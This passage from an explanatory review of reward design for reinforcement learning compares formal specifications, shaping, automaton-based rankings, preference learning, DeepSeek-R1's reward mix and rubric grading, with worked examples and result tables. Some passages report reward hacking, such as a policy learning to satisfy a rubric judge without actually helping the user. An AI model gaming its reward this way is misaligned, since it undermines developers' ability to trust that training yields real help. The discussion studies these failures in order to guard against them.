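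These gains came with a learning algorithm that explores one edge thoroughly before moving to the next. With another algorithm, which spreads its effort over all the edges, the agent never completed the later stages of the 100-room task. AutoSpec can make rare successes common, but it needs some successful runs to learn from. Here it had none, so it could not repair anything.

The original specifications in these experiments were all logically correct, but they failed because their regions were too coarse. Someone who writes a formula may therefore have to tune regions and waypoints, much as someone who writes a reward by hand tunes its terms.

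### Learning without an automaton

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) presents a method that avoids both the large automaton and the hand-made hints. It trains two neural networks, a predictor and an actor. The predictor uses the whole history of a run to estimate the chance that the current policy will go on to satisfy the specification. The actor chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features.

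These features can replace the automaton's state because progress on a task usually changes the chance of success. A coffee robot standing outside the office is more likely to succeed if it already has the coffee, so the network has to record whether it does in order to predict well. Software still has to check each finished run against the specification, but nobody has to build an automaton.

Brozovich and colleagues prove that the features are sufficient for optimal behaviour if different stages of the task always have clearly different chances of success from the same place. That condition can fail, because a robot that still needs the mail might be as likely to finish as one that still needs the coffee. The predictor is then not trained to tell the two apart. The condition also fails early in training, when the chance of success is close to zero at every stage.

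In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, visit a third whenever it had passed a fourth, stay off a fifth, and avoid a second robot on patrol. It received a reward of 1 each time it completed the task. In the other test, the task was to run one errand any number of times, then a different errand exactly as many times, which no finite automaton can express. The reward was the number of repetitions. CyclER, an earlier method, needs an automaton, so the researchers capped the count at 15 for it, and the automaton still had 137 states.

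| Method | Four-legged robot, average reward | Matching errands, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | 0.0905 ± 0.0027 | 7.37 ± 3.56 |
| CyclER | 0.0724 ± 0.0216 | 2.0 |
| LCER, another automaton method | 0.0566 ± 0.0328 | Not tested |
| GRPO alone | Not tested | 1.0 |

Actor-Predictor beat CyclER by 25% on the four-legged robot, but CyclER's results varied so much between runs that the gap could be partly luck. Actor-Predictor learned more slowly than the other two methods because it had neither the automaton's state nor any shaping. The result on matching errands is more convincing. Four of five training runs reached nine repetitions of each errand, although the fifth never got beyond one.

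Much of that gain came from how the method weights rewards. Before GRPO compares the runs in a group, Actor-Predictor replaces each reward R with exp(βR). Suppose four of eight runs score 0, three score 1 and one scores 2. With β = 1, a run that scores 1 has an advantage of 0.14, so training makes it slightly more likely. With β = 10, its advantage is −0.38, the same as for a run that scores 0, and only the best run has a positive advantage. The policy trained with β = 1 converged on a single repetition, while β = 10 gave the result in the table. The weighting helps with tasks that have degrees of success, but it makes no difference when the reward is always 0 or 1, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

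### Adjusting weights and settings

Hand-written rewards don't need an automaton, and their dense feedback shortens each training run, but tuning their weights takes many runs. A designer who tries three values for each of five weights has 243 combinations to test, which takes about ten days at an hour per run. With ten weights there are 59,049 combinations, which would take almost seven years. Designers avoid testing every combination by using their judgement and changing a few weights at a time, but each new term can still upset the balance among the existing ones.

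Systems such as Eureka give some of this work to a language model. This saves the engineer time but uses more computing, typically 40 training runs per task in the benchmark described earlier.

Formal methods don't remove the need for tuning either. For the errand task, Brozovich and colleagues tried five episode lengths, seven learning rates, eight values of β and several values of four other settings. The specification stayed the same throughout, so they couldn't change the task by mistake, as engineers can when they adjust the reward itself. But they still had to run the training many times and look at the results. On the four-legged robot, episodes shorter than those they chose made rewards too rare.

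### Paying for judgements

The cost of human comparisons depends mainly on how long each one takes. Christiano and colleagues' raters spent at most five hours on a task, so a reward function cost at most $100 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Each comparison takes far longer when raters must judge a long report or a large program. Even at one minute per comparison, labelling the 40 million pairs behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* by hand would take about 670,000 hours and cost $13 million at the same wage. If an AI judgement costs one cent, the same number of labels would cost $400,000. This saving explains why developers accept the risk that one AI judge's bias spreads through the whole dataset.

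More labels also bring diminishing returns. If 80 of 100 raters prefer the dry route, the standard error of that share is 4 percentage points. Halving it takes 400 raters, and halving it again takes 1,600. A larger reward model can make better use of the same labels, but it can't recover information that the raters didn't give.

Raters also need to make many more comparisons to catch rare events. If one run in 1,000 goes to the loading bay where the coffee robot gets stuck, 5,000 random comparisons will include about ten such runs. If one run in a million goes there, it takes five million comparisons to include that many. A designer who already knows about the loading bay can forbid it in one line of a formula or a hand-written reward, however rarely the robot goes there. Raters are more useful for problems that nobody anticipated, provided those problems appear in the runs they see.

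### Translating requirements into specifications

Proof checkers and program verifiers need no raters, but someone has to state each task formally. *Re:Form* cites an estimate that works out to 4.4 hours per beginner-level program. At that rate, one person working full time would need about ten years to write specifications for the 4,500 programs in the paper's reinforcement learning stage.

Machine translation into formal language makes large training sets practical if the training can tolerate mistakes, as AlphaProof's did. But in a specification for a working robot or a payment system, a mistranslated requirement leads to a proof of the wrong property.

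The chance of an error also grows with the number of requirements. If a system has 20 requirements and a translator gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. At 0.99 the figure is 82%. A person therefore has to check the translations. Since reading formulas is unreliable, they will probably have to judge example runs, which brings back some of the human effort that the formal approach was meant to save.

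## Designs that combine the approaches

A designer can use different approaches for different parts of a system. For a delivery robot, the designer can write the rules as a formula, use shaping to make them easier to learn, and use human feedback to decide how much a smooth ride matters. But a proof about one part may no longer hold after the designer combines the parts.

### Ranked requirements as a potential

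*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) turns a list of formal requirements into a shaping reward. The designer puts each requirement into one of three classes. Safety requirements must hold throughout a run, the target is the one goal the robot has to reach, and comfort requirements should hold as often as possible. Software then scores each requirement from 0 to 1 in every state. Safety scores are always 0 or 1, while the others rise gradually as the robot gets closer to meeting the requirement.

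With one requirement in each class, and scores s for safety, t for the target and c for comfort, the potential is

Ψ = s + s·t + s·t·c.

Suppose the coffee robot is on a dry floor, halfway to the office and moving smoothly, so s = 1, t = 0.5 and c = 1. The potential is then 2. If the robot moves jerkily and c falls to 0.4, the potential is 1.7. If it steps onto the wet floor, s and the potential are both 0, however close the office is. The designer doesn't have to choose weights, but still has to decide how quickly each score falls as the robot gets further from meeting a requirement.

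At each step, the agent earns 1 if the target condition holds, plus the change in the potential, Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s). Berducci and colleagues prove that this shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged when there is no discounting, but they used the same formula when training with γ = 0.99. With discounting, the correct shaping reward is γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), so their formula adds an extra (1 − γ)Ψ(s′). The agent therefore earns 1% of the next state's potential at every step just for being safe, comfortable and near the target. The definition also doesn't set the potential to 0 in final states, as it should.

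These departures from the theorem may have been useful because the base reward depends only on the target. Shaping that followed the theorem exactly would have let the comfort requirements affect how the agent learned, but not which policies were optimal.

Berducci and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. The table gives the share of test runs that met every safety requirement and reached the target. "Handcrafted" is the reward supplied with each environment. "Equal weights" adds up a separate reward for each requirement. "One formula" is TLTL, an earlier method that joins all the requirements with "and" and rewards the agent at the end of a run according to the formula's margin.

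| Task | Handcrafted | Equal weights | One formula | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with an obstacle | 78% | 90% | 0% | 87% |
| Lunar lander with an obstacle | 72% | 91% | 0% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker | 99% | 40% | 45% | 96% |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 29% | 3% | 0% | 85% |
| Driving alone | 74% | 69% | 32% | 73% |
| Following another car | 97% | 73% | 12% | 99% |
| Four-legged robot | 96% | 73% | 0% | 90% |
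| Humanoid robot | 99% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

HPRS did better than the handcrafted reward on four tasks and worse on the other four. The paper claims that HPRS came within 5% of the best method on every task. If 5% means percentage points, this is true for a combined score that includes comfort. But when the score counts only safety and target, HPRS was 25 points behind on the humanoid task.

The evidence against the other automatic methods is stronger. Humanoids trained on one formula stayed safe in 99% of runs but never reached the target. Such a formula depends only on the smallest margin, so the agent may get no reward for progress on anything else. Weighted sums were sensitive to the weights. When safety counted twice as much as the target and four times as much as comfort, the four-legged robot's success rate fell from 73% to 7%.

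### Monitors that reward partial success

A reward machine built from a formula usually gives its reward only when the agent completes the task. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds monitors that reward the agent at every step according to how fully it has satisfied the formula so far. Each basic fact has a value between 0 and 1. As with the margins described earlier, "always" takes the lowest value so far and "eventually" takes the highest. The monitor stores these values in registers.

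In their version of cart-pole, a cart has to balance a pole while moving to a goal. The pole's balance is

(0.209 − |angle|)/0.209,

or 0 if the angle is larger than 0.209 radians. If the angle is 0.02, then 0.10, then 0.05, the balance is 0.90, 0.52 and 0.76. The monitor for "always balanced" therefore stores 0.90, 0.52 and 0.52. A Boolean monitor, which records only true or false, would treat all three steps as equally good. The quantitative monitor registers the wobble, but gives no credit for straightening the pole afterwards.

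Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the stored value always equals the formula's value on the run. This guarantee covers the reward at each step, but it doesn't ensure that a policy with the highest total reward satisfies the formula best. Suppose a robot must eventually reach a desk, and a run lasts 12 steps. If it immediately reaches a spot worth 0.9 and stays there, it collects 10.8. If it scores 0 for nine steps while going around a puddle and then reaches the desk, it collects only 3, although its final value is 1.

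In the paper's definition of the learning problem, the agent's state includes the monitor's current stage but not its registers, so the same action can earn different rewards in situations that look the same to the agent.

They compared the quantitative monitors with Boolean ones and with each environment's handcrafted reward in 12 environments. A separate measure of task completion, hidden from the agent, gave the results. These are averages over the whole of training, so they reflect both how fast an agent learned and how well it ended up. Five of the environments show the range:

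| Environment | Handcrafted | Boolean | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car (driving out of a valley) | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake (crossing a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Taxi (collecting and dropping off a passenger) | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Conveyor Belt (a safety test on a grid) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

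The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, all but Frozen Lake, though often only slightly. Adalat and Belardinelli note that in small grids, simple distance measures can mislead an agent because they ignore obstacles. The handcrafted reward did best in nine environments. In some of these, it had the advantage of using information that the agent never observes, while the monitors used only the agent's observations and actions.

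This design enforces safety formulas more strictly than a weighted sum does. Once the agent breaks one, every monitor stops giving rewards, and the agent receives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run. A robot can't make up for a wet floor by delivering more coffee, but it may still take the risk if the floor is rarely wet and the delivery is valuable enough.

### Rewards from a verified model of a train

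A formal model can also show how early a danger begins. Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, started from a verified model of a train protection system. It is a hybrid-system model, which combines continuous motion with separate control decisions. If a lower speed limit lies ahead, the controller must brake once the remaining distance is no more than

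S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε).

Here v is the current speed, d is the upcoming speed limit, A and B are the maximum acceleration and braking, and ε is the time between decisions. The first term is the distance needed to slow from v to d. The second term allows for what the vehicle might do before the next decision.

They applied the model to a simulated car that can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² and makes ten decisions per second. At one point the limit drops from 80 to 40 km/h. According to the formula, a car travelling at 80 km/h has to start braking S ≈ 66 metres before the sign. An ordinary speeding penalty would apply only once the car was already speeding.

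A tool called ModelPlex converts the verified model into a formula that a program can check for each action. Qian and Mitsch measure how far an action satisfies or breaks this formula, and use the result as the safety part of the reward. They prove that a positive value means the action satisfies the formula and a negative value means it doesn't. But the measure mixes speeds, distances and accelerations, so they had to rescale some parts by hand to make a broken speed limit matter more than unusually strong brakes.

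In the simplest version, the agent receives the ordinary reward for driving, plus a penalty whenever it violates the formula. Training settled after about 1,250 rounds, compared with 3,000 for the hand-tuned reward. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two rewards differ and the hand-tuned agent's learning rate was ten times higher. The new agents generally kept further below the speed limit, but some still broke it where the next limit was lower, the situation the braking formula covers.

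The proof therefore didn't apply to the trained agent. It covers a controller that always obeys the formula, whereas an agent can accept the penalty or fail to learn to avoid it. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield that blocks unsafe actions. The proof would then apply to every action the car took, as far as the model matches the car.

Another experiment replaced the penalty for speeding with a potential-based term that uses the safety measure as the potential. By the shaping theorem, such a term can't change which policy is best, so the best policy depends only on the remaining rewards, which concern slow driving, energy and jerky movement. The agents trained this way satisfied the formula, but exact potential-based shaping is unsuitable for enforcing a rule that the base reward leaves out.

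### An automaton in place of the raters

Preference learning needs comparisons between runs. In *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), an automaton makes these comparisons instead of a person, and a reward model learns from the resulting rankings. The aim is to avoid choosing a reward value for every transition, which the designer of a reward machine must do.

The automaton tracks how many subgoals a run has completed in the right order. The run's score is

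score = w_s × (subgoals completed) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

with w_s much larger than w_d. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and then the mail, with w_s = 100 and w_d = 1. A run that has the coffee and ends 2 steps from the mail scores 98. One that has the coffee and ends 9 steps away scores 91, and one that ends a single step from the coffee scores −1. With w_s = 50, the scores would be 48, 41 and −1. The order is the same, and the reward model learns only from the order.

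For each pair, training raises the learned reward of the better run until it exceeds that of the other by a fixed margin. The learned reward depends on the automaton's state as well as the robot's, so it can reflect the order of the subgoals. The "static" version learns the reward once from random runs. In the "dynamic" version, the automaton ranks new runs as the policy improves, much as Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons from people.

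Alinejad and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal for the true objective, but they assume most of what a designer would want to know. For example, they assume that after training on enough pairs, the learned return is within a small error of the true return on most runs. Rankings alone can't ensure this, because the same rankings can fit rewards that favour different routes, as in the example of the coffee robot's penalty K. Accuracy on most runs is also a weak condition, because a policy may learn to seek out the runs where the error is larger.

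They tested the method on four grid worlds, a car collecting items on hilly ground and a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, pick up an item and deliver it. The baselines included a handcrafted reward, a reward machine and another method based on temporal logic. The dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the grid worlds, and both versions were competitive in the other two. Both versions beat all the baselines in the car and warehouse tasks.

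It isn't clear that learning from rankings caused the improvement. The rankings used the distance to the next subgoal, while the reward machine gave a reward of 1 for each step of progress through the automaton and subtracted 0.1 per move. A fairer test would add the same distances to the reward machine as a shaping potential.

An automaton is cheaper and more consistent than human raters, but it can't detect that the designer forgot the wet floor. The method therefore uses the procedure of preference learning without its main benefit, the knowledge that people add.

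### People set the weights and the formula stays fixed

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, keep that benefit but limit what people can change. An engineer writes the formula, and each part of it, or each moment in time, has a positive weight. The weights are then fitted to people's comparisons. "And" takes the smaller of the two weighted margins:

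score = min(w₁m₁, w₂m₂)

The table shows how two sets of weights rank the three runs from an earlier section, in which a robot had to stay more than 0.5 metres from a puddle and come within 1 metre of a desk.

| Run | Puddle margin | Desk margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −2.0 |

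The first set of weights fits someone who prefers A because they want the robot to keep well away from the puddle, and the second fits someone who prefers B because they want it to stop right at the desk. No positive weights can rank C above A or B, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so the learned score would rank C last even if every rater preferred it.

This is a guarantee about the learned score, and it holds even when raters are biased or careless. It also prevents raters from correcting the engineer. If they prefer C because half a metre is needlessly far from a puddle, the method can't learn that preference.

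The guarantee also applies to single runs, not to averages over several. Suppose one policy always scores 0.3, while another scores 0.5 in nine runs out of ten and breaks the safety rule in the tenth, scoring −0.2. Reinforcement learning on these scores would favor the second policy because its average is higher, at 0.43. Karagulle and colleagues avoid this problem by planning each path in advance with a known model of the robot's motion.

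Finding the best weights is hard because they multiply the margins inside nested minimums and maximums. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums that a standard solver can handle, since log(wm) = log w + log m. Logarithms need positive numbers, so software first removes the parts of the calculation whose sign differs from the final score's. Those parts can't affect the score, whatever their weights.

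Neither of the two experiments used human raters. In the first, the researchers made up preferences between five pairs of paths for a simulated robot. Reversing one preference changed the robot's path, so the method responds to small changes in preferences.

The second experiment used Formula 1 results from Monza. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops and similar factors, and its weights were fitted to the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024. For drivers who finished the race, the fitted formula ordered 92.9% of the training pairs correctly, compared with 86.7% for weights found by random search. On the 2025 race, the fitted weights scored 81.7% and the random-search weights 82.5%, so the better fit didn't lead to better predictions. The choice of formula mattered more when the data included drivers who dropped out. Without the lap-time part, accuracy was 90.2% in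 training but only 64.7% on the 2025 race, compared with 85.3% on both for the full formula.

### How language model developers divide the work

Language model developers mostly combine rewards by using a different one for each kind of prompt. DeepSeek used answer matching and unit tests for mathematics and code, according to its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that they were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken extra computing and complicated the process.

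General requests have no stored answer, so reward models scored the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, to interfere less with the model's reasoning, while the harmlessness score covered the reasoning too. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This amounts to stopping before further optimisation against the reward models starts to make the responses worse.

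The model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek also added a hand-written reward for the share of words in the intended language. It reports that this slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. None of the checks was a formal proof, but Lean or Dafny could replace the tests without changing what the other rewards do.

NVIDIA's 2026 recipe for Nemotron 3 Super uses different approaches at different training stages, with human feedback last. Such recipes show what developers found workable, but not how much of the result depends on the order of the stages.

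With GRPO, one training run can use rewards on different scales if each prompt gets only one kind of reward. GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a test that gives 0 or 1 can be used alongside a reward model that gives scores around 20. If both rewards are added together for a single answer, the developer has to choose weights, and a high score for style can outweigh a failed test.

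### Rubrics

Many requests fall between a proof, which is clearly right or wrong, and a pure matter of taste. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of written criteria that a language model applies to each answer. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, traces the idea to education, where scoring each criterion separately reduces the influence of the grader's general impression.

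People can read a rubric and change a line, as they can with a specification, but a neural network decides whether an answer meets each line, and like a reward model, it can be wrong. Human experts write some rubrics, but language models now write many, often a new one for each prompt.

Consider the chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its rubric might have three criteria: correct facts about grants (weight 5), a mention of help for low-income students (weight 3) and a useful tip for the essay (weight 2). One answer mentions grants and has a good tip, but makes up a rule about who qualifies. Another is accurate and has a good tip, but leaves out financial help. There are several ways to turn the verdicts into a reward:

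| Method | Answer with the made-up rule | Answer without financial help |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Factual errors cancel the reward | 0 | 0.7 |
| Reward only if every criterion is met | 0 | 0 |

The second method works like HPRS, where failing a safety requirement cancels the credit for the other requirements. The third is the strictest, but if no answer in a group meets every criterion, GRPO gets no training signal from that group. Some developers also use ordinary code to check requirements such as format and the language model to check the rest.

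Another option is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than scoring each criterion separately and combining the results by formula, under otherwise equal conditions. A likely reason is that criteria overlap and their importance depends on the answer, which fixed weights can't reflect. However, the developer can no longer trace the reward to particular criteria, which was one reason for writing a rubric.

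A policy can also hack a rubric. If the criteria stay fixed throughout training, the policy may learn to mention financial help in a way that satisfies the judge but doesn't help a student. Some developers add criteria by hand when they notice such tricks. Others have a model rewrite the rubric during training, based on the policy's latest answers. This can catch new tricks sooner, but it takes more computing and can make training less stable. The rubric used to train the final model may also differ from the one a person approved at the start.
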